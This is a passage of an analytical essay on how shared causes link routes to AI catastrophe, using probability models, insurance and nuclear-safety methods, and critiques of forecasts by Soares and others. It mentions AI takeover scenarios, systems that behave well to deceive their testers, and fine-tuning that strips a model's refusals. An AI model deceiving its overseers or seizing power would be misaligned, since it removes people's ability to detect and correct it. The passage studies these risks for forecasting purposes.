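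*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that risks from a complex technology rarely have single, independent sources, and recommends Bayesian networks among other tools. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events and states joined by arrows, with conditional probabilities attached to the arrows. Here it would have one node for the state of the world and an arrow from that node to each route. For five routes it needs eleven numbers (w, five probabilities for the bad world and five for the good) instead of 31. It needs fewer because it assumes that the state accounts for all the dependence between routes, a strong assumption that has to be defended for the particular state chosen.

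### The bad-worlds claim

If bad worlds nearly always end in catastrophe and good worlds almost never do, total risk is close to the chance of being in a bad world. The claim has three premises:

1. The routes share a state that makes them all likely or all unlikely.
2. B is close to 1, so few bad worlds escape every route.
3. G is close to 0, so few good worlds have a catastrophe.

The total is then close to w, and the error is exactly

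total risk − w = (1 − w)G − w(1 − B).

Using w as the total chance of catastrophe leaves out catastrophes in good worlds, which have probability (1 − w)G, and wrongly counts bad worlds without a catastrophe, which have probability w(1 − B). If good worlds are safe, the total is only 0.6 percentage points below w when w is 20%. It is 16.4 points below when w is 50%, because a bad world with five routes at 20% each still has about a one-in-three chance of avoiding catastrophe.

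If risk gathers in bad worlds, routes after the first few add almost nothing to the total risk, because they mostly occur in worlds that already have a catastrophe. Suppose bad worlds have a probability of 20%, each route independently has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in them, and good worlds are safe. One route then gives a total risk of 10%, two give 15%, three give 17.5% and five give 19.4%. Twenty routes give 20.0%, compared with 88% for twenty fully independent routes with a 10% chance each.

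So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, makes this argument in reverse. So8res is the forum name of Nate Soares, who puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI above 90% within the lifetimes of people now living. His post lists many things that must all go right for humanity to survive, each of which is therefore also a way to fail. They include a workable plan for deploying the first powerful systems safely, and organisations able to tell a real solution from a fake one. Soares accepts that multiplying the chances of success would be a mistake, since they all depend on how competent humanity turns out to be. He writes that listing further problems cannot lower his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence.

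For Soares, a bad world is one in which humanity handles AI as badly as he thinks it handled the Covid-19 pandemic. In the notation above, the chance of survival is at least (1 − w)(1 − G), however many routes to failure are listed. This lower bound is close to zero if w is very high, as he believes. Dependence between routes lowers total risk compared with independence, but a forecaster who accepts all three premises can still be almost certain of disaster.

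Soares's floor equals 1 − w only if competent worlds are safe. He leaves misuse out of his model and says that if humanity cleared every hurdle on his list, the remaining risks would look "much more moderate and tractable". So on his view G is small but not zero.

A commenter on the post, titotal, objected to the premise that bad worlds nearly always end in catastrophe, pointing out that failing to align AI systems isn't the same as an existential catastrophe. The argument also needs the claim that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which the post neither states nor defends. Rob Bensinger, who edited the post, replied that human scientific ability is an evolutionary accident and that much greater ability is possible. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed some 2,500 years of accumulated human play at Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself, and called this a strong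 hint rather than a proof. Go has fixed rules and a program can easily practise it millions of times, neither of which is true of seizing power. If unaligned systems fail to take over a quarter of the time, then a w defined by unsolved alignment overstates the risk from takeover by a third.

The online essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* divides possible worlds by whether AI alignment can be solved in the way engineers usually work, by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. It argues that humanity probably survives in worlds where this method works, so the dangerous worlds are mostly those where it fails. The method could fail because capabilities jump suddenly and the first attempt has to be right, because a system behaves well to deceive its testers, or because developers train away the visible signs of a problem without fixing it. The essay compares this last case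 to a software company that pays its developers for reducing the number of error messages. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, and the customers are no better off.

This is a better state for the two-world model, since an observer could in principle tell whether trial and error was working before any catastrophe occurred. But it casts doubt on the premise that bad worlds nearly always end in catastrophe. The essay's own example is leaded petrol, whose harm to the brain took decades to become clear, and which did great damage without threatening civilisation. The essay also accepts that large organisations hide problems all the time, and attributes humanity's survival so far to the difficulty of wiping out the species with twentieth-century capabilities. A failure of trial and error therefore leads to catastrophe only when it coincides with systems powerful enough to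 cause one. If the definition of the bad world leaves out capability, B will be well below 1.

### When good worlds are only fairly safe

The claim is even more sensitive to the premise that good worlds are safe. Suppose each of the five routes has a 2% probability in the good world, and w is still 20%. To keep each route probability at 10%, the bad-world figure must be (0.10 − 0.8 × 0.02)/0.2, or 42%. Then

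B = 1 − 0.58⁵ = 93.4% and G = 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

Total risk is 0.2 × 93.4% + 0.8 × 9.6% = 26.4%, with 18.7 points from bad worlds and 7.7 from good worlds. This is 6.4 points above w (20%), or about a third more than the claim implies, even though each route is 21 times as likely in a bad world as in a good one.

Good worlds contribute this much because there are four times as many of them as bad worlds, and because several small risks add up within each. Their contribution would fall below one percentage point only if each route had a probability of about 0.25% or less in a good world.

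Longer lists make the problem worse. With twenty routes at the same 42% and 2%, nearly every bad world has a catastrophe, but G rises to 33%. Total risk is 46.6%, and more than half of it comes from good worlds. Adding routes moves B closer to 1 but also raises G. Anyone arguing that long lists can't raise the total much beyond w therefore has to show that good worlds are safe from the whole list, including routes nobody has thought of yet.

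### Why a common driver lowers total risk

In every example so far with two kinds of world and more than one route, total risk is below what the independence formula gives for the same route probabilities. More generally, total risk is at most what the formula gives if the routes are independent within each kind of world and moving from one kind of world to another never makes one route more likely and another less likely.

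If all five routes have the same probability q in a given state, the chance of avoiding all of them is (1 − q)⁵. Lowering q from 10% to 0 raises that chance by 41 points, from 59% to 100%, while raising q from 10% to 20% lowers it by only 26 points, to 33%. A world equally likely to have q = 0 or q = 20% is therefore more likely to avoid catastrophe than one where q is always 10%. The same holds for other values of q because the curve is convex, falling steeply at first and then flattening out. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex curve is at least the curve's value at the average, so E[(1 − q)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of routes, E is the average over states and p is the average of q.

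Routes with unequal probabilities need an inequality due to the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev. Let f(s) be the chance of avoiding the pathogen in state s, and g(s) the chance of avoiding the cyberattack. Pick two states, s and t, at random and independently of each other. Whichever is safer from the pathogen is at least as safe from the cyberattack, so the differences f(s) − f(t) and g(s) − g(t) never have opposite signs, and their product is never negative. Averaging the product over all possible choices gives

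E[(f(s) − f(t))(g(s) − g(t))] = 2E[fg] − 2E[f]E[g] ≥ 0.

So E[fg] ≥ E[f]E[g]. The left side is the chance of avoiding both routes, and the right side is what that chance would be if the routes were independent. *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing, proves the inequality this way and adds that the two sides are equal only if the product is zero for almost every choice of states.

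The same argument extends to a third route. Since f and g are never negative and rise together, fg rises with them, so the argument still holds with fg in place of f and the chance of avoiding the third route in place of g. Adding the remaining routes one at a time in this way shows that the chance of avoiding all of them is at least the product of the separate chances.

Zucca (2007), in *An inequality for correlated measurable functions*, proves this version for any number of non-negative functions that move together, without requiring the states to have a natural order. Zucca also shows that, if none of the functions has an average of zero, the average of the product equals the product of the averages only when all but one of the functions are constant. So if no route is certain and at least two vary with the state, total risk is strictly below the independence figure. Jakubowski (2020),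 in *A complement to the Chebyshev integral inequality*, mentions a proof by other mathematicians that Chebyshev's inequality and Jensen's are equivalent, so the equal and unequal cases are more closely related than they look.

Zucca uses the example of a cycling time trial, in which a rider knows her chances of beating each rival and wants to know her chance of beating them all. If she and two rivals are equally good, she beats each of them half the time. Multiplying those two chances gives 25%, but she wins one race in three, since each of the three is equally likely to have the best time. Her own time is the shared cause, because a fast ride makes her more likely to beat both rivals and a slow one makes her less likely to beat either.

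The four unequal routes, at 20%, 10%, 5% and 2%, give a 33% chance of at least one catastrophe if they are independent. If all the risk instead falls in bad worlds, which have a probability of 25%, the routes have probabilities of 80%, 40%, 20% and 8% there. If the routes are independent within bad worlds, the chance of at least one catastrophe in those worlds, B, is 91%, and the overall chance is 22.8%.

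Both conditions in the theorem are necessary. Suppose bad worlds occur half the time, good worlds are safe, and each of five routes has a 20% chance in a bad world. If no two routes can occur in the same world, every bad world has exactly one catastrophe. The total risk is then 50%, the highest possible for five routes with a 10% chance each, even though all five depend on the same state. A shared cause can also raise the total if it pushes routes in opposite directions. If one route has a 20% chance in half of all worlds and none in the rest, and a second route has the reverse, the total is 20%, compared with 19% if the routes were independent.

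*Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) proves a stronger result for loans whose chances of default all rise with a common factor. When the loans depend more strongly on that factor, the portfolio's loss becomes larger "in convex order", which means that the average of any convex function of the loss rises or stays the same, while the average loss doesn't change. The result applies to AI catastrophe if each route that occurs counts as one unit of loss, so that the total loss is the number of routes that occur, N. The larger of 1 − N and 0 is a convex function of N. It equals 1 if no route occurs and 0 otherwise, so its average is the chance of avoiding every route. Total risk therefore falls or stays the same as the routes come to depend more strongly on the shared factor. Clustering is still a danger for banks, because they can absorb scattered defaults but not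 a large number at once, whereas total risk depends only on whether at least one catastrophe occurs.

### A continuous range of worlds

Two worlds are a simplification. Oversight and competition vary by degree, and a more realistic model lets the probability of each route take any value from 0 to 1, depending on the state. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, α and β. If q follows it, the average of q is α/(α + β), and the correlation between any two routes is 1/(α + β + 1). The chance of avoiding all n routes is

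β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1).

The number of routes that occur then has a beta-binomial distribution, one of the models of clustered defaults in *Dependent Defaults and Losses with Factor Copula Models* (2016).

For a route probability of 10% and a correlation of 0.2, α is 0.4 and β is 3.6. The chance of avoiding all five routes is 0.900 × 0.920 × 0.933 × 0.943 × 0.950, or 69.2%, so total risk is 30.8%. Each factor is the chance of avoiding one more route after avoiding the earlier ones, and the factors rise because each avoided route is evidence that the world is safe. At a correlation of 0.5, α is 0.1, β is 0.9 and total risk is 21.0%.

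| Correlation between any two routes | Total risk, two worlds with the good one safe | Total risk, beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| 0.1 | 34.3% | 35.3% |
| 0.2 | 28.8% | 30.8% |
| 0.5 | 17.8% | 21.0% |
| 0.8 | 12.2% | 14.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The two models have the same route probabilities and correlations, but their total probabilities differ by up to about three percentage points. The beta distribution includes many moderately dangerous worlds, in which one route may well occur without the others. At a correlation of 0.5, about 62% of worlds have less than a 1% chance of each route, and about 8% have more than a 50% chance. The remaining 30% are in between, and the two-world model with a safe good world has no worlds in that range.

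A correlation of 0.2, which is low by most standards, lowers the total probability by about ten percentage points from the independence figure. Bringing the total within a few points of the 10% minimum takes a correlation of around 0.8. The five routes would then have to be very closely linked, despite having causes as different as a pathogen release and a gradual handover of decisions to AI.

### What counts as a bad world

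The bad-worlds claim can be made true by definition. If a bad world is one in which a catastrophe happens, then B is 1, G is 0 and total risk equals w. This holds for any set of routes, including independent ones, so it gives no information about any of them.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* makes a milder version of the same mistake. It argues that because humanity probably survives where trial and error works, worlds where AI kills everyone are generally worlds where trial and error fails. This doesn't follow from the premise alone. Suppose trial and error fails in only 5% of worlds and always leads to catastrophe there, while the other 95% of worlds have a 10% risk, so humanity still probably survives in them. Total risk is 14.5%, and about two-thirds of the catastrophes occur in worlds where trial and error works. Most catastrophes happen in bad worlds only if wB is greater than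 (1 − w)G, which depends partly on how common bad worlds are.

The definition of a bad world is informative only if it rests on causes, such as whether the leading developers can still find out what their systems are capable of before releasing them. B and G are then matters of fact and may not support the claim. The results also depend on where the analyst draws the line between good and bad worlds. In the beta model with a correlation of 0.5, suppose a world is bad if each route is more than 50% likely there. Bad worlds then make up 7.7% of the total and nearly always end in catastrophe, but G is about 14%, and total risk, at 21.0%, is almost three times w. If the line is at 10% instead, w is 21.8%, very close to total risk, yet B is only 82% and G is 4%. The match is close because treating B as 100% and G as zero introduces two errors of three to four points that largely cancel out, so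 it is no evidence that the worlds fall into two clear groups.

### Whether w is easier to estimate than the total

The formula replaces one unknown number with three. When B is near 1 and G is near 0, an error of one percentage point in w, the chance of a bad world, produces an error of about one point in the total. The formula helps only if an analyst can estimate the chance of a bad world better than the chance of a catastrophe.

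Lenders can learn from past recessions, but the paper on robust mixture models notes that defaults are rare and the data very limited, so it calculates upper and lower bounds on losses instead of trusting a single model. AI has had no past catastrophes, so estimates of w rest on comparisons. So8res cites the American government's ban on private Covid-19 testing and its seizure of protective equipment that states had bought. He thinks it is wishful thinking to hope that an early AI accident would wake people up. Another commenter on the post, RAB, thinks such a warning followed by a huge effort is one way things could go well. So8res and RAB could agree about every route and still choose very different values of w.

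There is a partial way round this, which is to work out w from judgments about the routes. Rearranging the equation for a route probability gives

w = (p − g)/(b − g).

If each route has a probability of 10% overall, 50% in a bad world and 2% in a good one, w must be 16.7%, and total risk is 24.2%. This consistency check stops an analyst from choosing values of w, b and g that contradict the route probabilities. But total risk depends heavily on b. If b is 30%, w is 28.6% and total risk is 30.6%. If b is 80%, w is 10.3% and total risk is 18.9%. The analyst still has to judge how likely a worldwide cyberattack would be if oversight had failed, but that is a narrower question than how likely any AI catastrophe is.

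### New shared causes can raise the route probabilities

All the comparisons between dependence and independence hold the route probabilities fixed. This isolates the effect of dependence, but an analyst who discovers a shared cause may have to revise those probabilities too.

Suppose an analyst starts with five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 10%, for a total risk of 41%. The analyst then learns that developers are much less able to monitor their systems than it had seemed, and now thinks there is a 50% chance of a bad world, where each route independently has a probability of 50%, and a 50% chance of a good world with no risk. Each route's overall probability rises to 25%, and total risk rises to 0.5 × 96.9%, or 48.4%. If the routes were independent at 25% each, total risk would be 76%, so the dependence lowers it a great deal, but it is still higher than before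 the discovery.

If each route has a 50% probability of catastrophe in bad worlds and none in good worlds, the discovery leaves total risk at 41% when w is about 42%, which makes each route's overall probability about 21%. If the discovery raises each route's probability from 10% to less than 21%, total risk falls, even though each danger looks worse on its own. Whether total risk rises or falls depends on how much of the shared cause was already included in the original 10% estimate.

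The 10% figures are especially likely to leave out causes that weaken safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that catastrophe is much more probable if the techniques meant to prevent it tend to fail in the same circumstances. If they do, an analyst who calculated a route's 10% by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards will have set it too low. The effect of an intervention also depends on whether it makes bad worlds rarer or makes the routes less likely within them. An analyst who learns that the routes have a common cause should check whether the 10% figures already account for it before recalculating the total.

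## Bad worlds as facts and as gaps in knowledge

Routes can depend on one another because of something that happens in the world, or because of something a forecaster doesn't know. For example, competition between AI companies may turn fierce over the next decade, which would make most of the routes more likely. In contrast, the difficulty of giving AI systems safe goals is probably already fixed, but nobody knows how hard it is. If it turns out to be very hard, a forecaster will have to raise several estimates at once, even though the difficulty itself won't have changed.

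Risk analysts call uncertainty about chance events *aleatory* and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge *epistemic*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses both terms in NUREG-1855, its guidance on uncertainty in the risk assessments of nuclear plants. For example, whether a particular pump fails tonight is an aleatory question, while how often pumps of that type fail is an epistemic one, because the rate exists but analysts have too few records to estimate it precisely.

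Both kinds of uncertainty fit the two-world formula. The chance of a bad world, w, can be the chance that competition turns fierce or the strength of a forecaster's belief that alignment is hard. A claim that competition links the routes needs evidence of how likely competition is to intensify and how much more dangerous each route would then become. A claim that ignorance links them needs evidence that the separate estimates rest on the same unknown. One test is to ask which estimates would change if we learned the answer. Learning that alignment is easy would greatly lower the probability of a takeover, but might do little to the probability that a small group releases a pathogen.

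Dependence that comes from ignorance also varies from person to person. A researcher who knew exactly how hard alignment is could treat the routes as independent, while a less informed forecaster would have to treat them as linked, and both would be reasoning correctly.

### The state-of-knowledge correlation

When a nuclear plant has many pumps of one type, analysts usually estimate each pump's failure rate from the same pooled records. If the records make that type look more reliable than it is, the estimate is too low for every pump. The NRC calls this the *state-of-knowledge correlation*, which Apostolakis and Kaplan described in a 1981 paper.

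The same thing can happen with routes to an AI catastrophe. Suppose the five routes all have the same probability, but a forecaster doesn't know what it is and thinks 1% and 19% equally likely. Given either value, the routes are independent. The average is 10%, so the forecaster gives each route a 10% probability. Total risk is 4.9% if the true figure is 1%, and 65.1% if it is 19%. The forecaster's total risk is the average of the two, 35.0%, which is lower than the 41% that comes from putting 10% into the independence formula.

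A simulation that mistakenly picks 1% or 19% separately for each route gives a total of 41%, because low and high values mix within most runs. To get 35.0%, it has to pick once per run and use that value for all five routes. The NRC tells analysts to do this for components whose failure rates come from the same data.

For a system that fails only if several parts fail together, shared ignorance has the opposite effect and raises the probability of failure. The NRC gives the example of two valves in parallel, where the system fails only if neither opens. Each valve has an average failure probability of 0.15%, and multiplying the two averages gives about 2.3 failures in a million. But if both valves have the same unknown failure rate, the right figure is the average of the square of that rate, which is 6 in a million, or 2.7 times as high. The average of a square exceeds the square of the average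 by the variance, so the error from multiplying the averages grows with the analysts' uncertainty.

In the five-route example, the chance that all five occur is about 1 in 8,000 under the shared unknown and 1 in 100,000 under independence. The shared unknown raises that chance but lowers the chance that at least one route occurs. Both effects can arise in the same fault tree. An analyst who ignores a shared unknown may underestimate a route's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps as if they were independent, then overestimate the chance of at least one catastrophe by treating the routes as independent.

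The NRC warns analysts not to confuse the state-of-knowledge correlation with common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components. Allowing for one doesn't account for the other. Suppose the routes' shared probability is again either 1% or 19%, and competition is equally likely to be fierce, which multiplies that probability by 1.5, or mild, which halves it. Each route still averages 10%. Allowing only for the uncertain level of competition lowers the total risk from 41% to 39.1%, and allowing only for ignorance of the shared probability lowers it to 35.0%. Allowing for both lowers it to 32.6%.

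In nuclear plants, the correlation matters less as operators collect separate data on each use of a component. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable records, and they can easily start all five estimates from one general judgment, such as how well institutions cope with new technology.

### What one avoided or realised route reveals

If routes are dependent, the outcome of one is evidence about the others. Suppose bad worlds have a probability of 20%, each route has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in a bad world, and good worlds are safe. Out of 1,000 worlds, 200 are bad, and the pathogen route causes a catastrophe in 100 of those. If the pathogen danger passes without a catastrophe, 900 worlds remain possible, and 100 of them are bad. The chance of a bad world falls from 20% to 11%, and the risk from the next route falls from 10% to 5.6%.

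If the pathogen route does occur, the probability of each of the other four rises to 50%, as in the previous section, and the chance that at least one of them also occurs is 94%. If the routes were independent, the next one would still have a 10% probability after one catastrophe, or after four routes had passed without one.

| Routes avoided so far | Chance of a bad world | Risk from the next route | Total risk from all remaining routes |
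|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 19.4% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

These updates are large because the example is extreme. In a less extreme example, each route has a 2% risk in good worlds and a 42% risk in bad ones. Avoiding catastrophe on one route then lowers the chance of a bad world from 20% to 13%, and the next route's risk to 7.2%. If a catastrophe does occur through one route, the risk from each of the others rises to about 36% rather than 42%, because there is a 16% chance that the catastrophe was bad luck in a good world.

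Avoiding a disaster is weak evidence of safety if the disaster was unlikely anyway. Suppose the shared probability is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Most worlds of either kind avoid catastrophe by any given route, so one escape lowers the risk from the next route only from 10% to 9.1%. One catastrophe raises it from 10% to 18.1%, so a forecaster with these beliefs should revise the estimate much more after a catastrophe than after an escape.

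How much the absence of a catastrophe lowers the chance of a bad world also depends on when the danger arises. In the example where bad worlds have a 50% chance of each of the five catastrophes, suppose half the period passes without any of them. If the danger is spread evenly over the period, the chance of a bad world has already fallen from 20% to about 4%. If the danger comes only from systems that nobody will build until the second half, the quiet years are no evidence and the chance is still 20%. Much of the disagreement over how reassuring AI's record so far should be is about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

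Surviving a risk is harder to interpret when the catastrophe would have left no survivors. Some philosophers argue that surviving such a risk is no evidence of safety, because nobody could have observed the alternative. On that view, the chance of a bad world stays at 20% after an escape. Others would count worlds as above and get 11%, because good worlds make up a larger share of the worlds that still have people in them. This dispute doesn't apply to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because survivors could observe it.

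### An attempt to map low-risk and high-risk worlds

The 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* tried to estimate how much the risk varies between the worlds that people might be living in. It was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that had put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. The survey behind the essay is now four years old, so its numbers are of historical interest, but the method and the debate over it are still instructive.

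The essay borrows the six-step structure of Carlsmith's report and considers only one route, an out-of-control AGI that permanently disempowers humanity. The author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, and asked how likely each step was if the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall probability, respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

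The next stage used a method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this to get 5,000 results. The essay treats each result as a possible world with its own level of risk. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The geometric mean, the essay's headline figure, was about 1.6%.

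The results lean towards low risk because one low answer makes the whole product small, and no high answer can make up for it, since multiplying by 100% changes nothing. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%.

Critics accepted the spread but objected to the headline figure. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two biased coins to flip, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the chosen coin lands heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is 9.9% for heads and also 9.9% for tails, so the two probabilities don't add up to 100%.

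The author replied that the essay had used the geometric mean of the *odds*, converted back into a probability. This method gets the coin example right, because odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 average out to even odds. It goes wrong when the two probabilities aren't symmetric around 50%. Suppose an event is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 49%. It happens 25% of the time, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Someone who relied on the 9% would turn down a bet that wins $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't, although that bet gains $5 on average.

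The author also argued that the geometric mean of odds is a sound default for combining forecasts, such as those the survey collected, and that any single figure hides the distribution that was the point of the essay. Both replies have some merit. If several people have estimated the same quantity, a geometric mean keeps one very high estimate from dominating the rest. But the essay presents its 5,000 results as possible worlds, and concludes that people more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. An event's overall probability is the arithmetic mean of its probabilities across possible worlds, by the same rule that gives each route its 10% in the two-world model. A forecaster can reasonably use geometric means to pool different people's answers to each question, but should then take an arithmetic mean over the resulting worlds.

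In the five-route example, the geometric mean of the odds for 1% and 19% corresponds to a probability of 4.6%. Putting that into the independence formula gives a total risk of about 21%, but the correct figure is 35.0%.

The essay gives the simple average of its results as perhaps 15%, and critics cited a figure of about 9.7%. Both are at least six times the headline figure. Random sampling can't explain the lower average, because the mean of a product of independent draws is the product of their means. If the 18.7% was calculated from arithmetic means, the simulation's average should therefore match it.

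Nuclear regulators settled on the arithmetic mean for comparing a plant's risk with safety limits. The NRC notes that in typical plant assessments the mean falls around the 70th to 80th percentile. It is therefore normal for most possible worlds to be less risky than the mean. The mean is high because a few worlds are very dangerous, and anyone betting on the outcome has to take those worlds into account.

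The essay's argument about planning is stronger. A policy designed for the average level of risk could suit neither a high-risk world nor a low-risk one. The essay compares this to a shop that cuts its trousers to fit the average person, who has slightly fewer than two legs, and so sells none. In a high-risk world it might be worth giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI for safety, while in a low-risk world something like the present approach to natural pandemics might be enough.

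The spread also affects total risk when there is more than one route. The three sets of beliefs below all give a single route a 10% probability, so a bet on that route alone should be the same under each. But if all five routes share the same unknown probability, the three sets give very different total risks.

| What the forecaster thinks the shared probability is | One route | At least one of five |
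|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | 10% | 41.0% |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 10% | 35.0% |
| 0.1% (90% likely) or 99.1% (10% likely) | 10% | 10.4% |

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* acknowledges that its method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, if the easiest way to build AGI is to copy a human brain, AGI might both arrive and be easy to align, so the answers about those two steps shouldn't vary separately. Sampling them separately makes the same mistake as the calculation for the two valves. Suppose one respondent gives two steps 90% each and another gives both 10%. Multiplying each respondent's answers gives 81% and 1%, an average of 41%. Drawing the answers separately often pairs one respondent's 90% with the other's 10%, and the average falls to 25%. The directly stated 23.2% is higher than the 18.7% from multiplication, which is consistent with pessimists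 about one step also being pessimists about the next. But respondents may simply have read the questions differently, and the paper acknowledges that some of the wording was ambiguous.

### Repeated exposure to a fixed but unknown risk

Writers on existential risk use "time of perils" for a period in which humanity can destroy itself and hasn't yet learned how to prevent it. Some have asked what would happen if civilisation got through that period, later collapsed, rebuilt itself and had to face the same dangers again. If the chance of getting through is 50% each time, the chance of getting through twice is 25% only if the two outcomes are independent.

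Multiplying the 50% chance of heads across ten tosses gives about a 0.1% chance of ten heads in a row. This is correct for a fair coin but wrong for a coin that has either two heads or two tails, when nobody knows which. The second coin also has a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss, but if it does, it will land heads every time, so the chance of ten heads in a row is 50%. If aligning AI is like the second coin, either feasible with the methods people will try or not, then a civilisation that managed it once would manage it again.

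Most risks fall between the two coins. Suppose each exposure carries the same risk, which is equally likely to be 1% or 19%.

| Exposures | Chance of surviving all, at an independent 10% each | Chance of surviving all, at a fixed 1% or 19% | Risk of the next exposure after surviving, if fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 59% | 65% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 35% | 51% | 3.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 30% | 1.0% |

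After 50 exposures, nearly all the worlds where the risk was 19% have had a catastrophe, so almost all the surviving worlds are ones where the risk was 1% all along. The survivors have learned which kind of world they are in, but the exposures haven't become safer.

The same reasoning applies to annual risks. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the probability of a catastrophe is 1% in the first year and 33% over fifty years, compared with about 40% over fifty years if the annual risk is known to be 1%. Compounding the average of an uncertain annual estimate therefore overstates the long-run risk.

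All of this assumes that the risk stays the same, which is more plausible for some routes than for others. The difficulty of alignment may be a fixed fact, but a civilisation that had lost its records would have to rediscover the solution, and might be less careful or less lucky the second time. Pathogen attacks look more like repeated tosses of a coin, because each year brings new people with new motives, though nobody knows how biased the coin is. Successive generations of AI systems fit neither model well, because each is more capable than the one before, so surviving weaker systems is only partial evidence that we would survive stronger ones.

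## Routes that make one another less likely

While fierce competition between developers makes every route to an AI catastrophe more likely, other conditions make one route more likely and another less likely. For instance, an AI system that reliably obeys its operators is less likely to seize power for itself, but more useful to operators who want to seize power. Such conditions can produce negative dependence, which for two routes always makes total risk higher than the independence formula gives.

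### How much a trade-off adds

Suppose that in half of all possible worlds, only route A can occur, and in the other half, only route B can. If each route has a 10% probability overall, the total risk is 20%, compared with 19% if the routes were independent. If each has a 40% probability, the total is 80%, compared with 64%, because every world has an 80% risk from the one route that can occur there.

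In both cases total risk equals the sum of the route probabilities, which is the upper Fréchet bound. If the routes were independent, total risk would be lower by p × p, the chance that both would occur.

| Probability of each route | Total if independent | Total if the routes never occur together | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99% | 2% | 0.01 points |
| 10% | 19% | 20% | 1 point |
| 20% | 36% | 40% | 4 points |
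| 40% | 64% | 80% | 16 points |

Negative dependence therefore hardly matters when the routes are unlikely, because the most it can do is remove coincidences that are already rare.

Most trade-offs are only partial. Suppose route A has a probability of p + d in half of the possible worlds and p − d in the other half, route B has the reverse, and the two are independent within each world. Total risk is then 2p − p² + d², which is d² higher than if the routes were independent overall. If each route averages 10% and varies between 2% and 18%, total risk rises from 19% to 19.6%. If each averages 40% and varies by the same ninefold ratio, between 8% and 72%, total risk rises from 64% to 74.2%.

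The same reasoning explains why the possible range for the five-route example extends much further below the independence figure of 41% than above it. On average, 1,000 worlds contain 500 catastrophes, however the routes depend on one another. Under independence, those 500 fall in about 410 worlds, so about 90 happen in worlds that already have one. Negative dependence can at most move those 90 into worlds that would otherwise have been safe, which raises the probability of at least one catastrophe by 9 points, to 50%. Positive dependence can put all 500 in 100 worlds, which lowers it by 31 points, to 10%.

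The range is less lopsided when each route is more likely. With five routes at 20% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 67% if the routes are independent, and dependence could lower that by 47 percentage points or raise it by 33.

### Alignment and misuse

The best-developed case for a trade-off between routes to AI catastrophe concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, Friederich (2023) argues that AGI would be a catastrophic danger even if it always tried to do what its operators wanted, because they could use it as a weapon or to run a dictatorship whose surveillance no opposition could escape. Benevolent operators would only postpone the problem, since power might corrupt them or someone worse might replace them.

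Friederich also points out that the danger from misaligned systems is greatest when people first build them and falls close to zero once developers know how to align them, while the danger from obedient systems lasts as long as the systems exist. Which danger is larger therefore depends on the period. A 0.5% annual risk of catastrophic misuse would accumulate to 20% over about 45 years, matching a one-time 20% risk of takeover, and to 39% over a century.

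*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) presents misalignment and misuse as a possible dilemma. It assumes an AGI that is far better than people at virtually all intellectual work, pursues goals and could overpower humanity if it tried. The dilemma is that a misaligned AGI would probably try, because power and resources help with almost any goal, while an aligned AGI would give the people it obeys the same ability to dominate everyone else. Those people could not get the system to carry out a long plan without some alignment, so successful alignment makes the most serious misuse possible.

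Their evidence comes from methods that AI companies already use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Constitutional AI gets the feedback from a model instead, and its developers acknowledged that it also makes harmful systems easier to train. Both methods aim to make models helpful and honest as well as harmless, and a helpful, honest model is more useful to someone planning an attack. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity directly and can make the model more or less honest. A small amount of extra training can also undo a model's refusals, so whoever controls the model can use these methods for new goals.

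This is evidence that the trade-off exists, but nobody has estimated how much a given improvement in alignment raises the probability of catastrophic misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion "necessarily speculative".

They also accept several objections to treating the two dangers as strict alternatives. A misaligned system might not seek extreme power, for example if its goals were limited in time and scope. They reply that developers have strong incentives to build systems that can plan and have open-ended goals. Another objection is that an AGI aligned with everyone whose interests matter would leave nobody outside the group to harm. They agree that this defeats the purely definitional argument, but doubt that it would protect people in practice, since someone could retrain the system to serve a smaller group.

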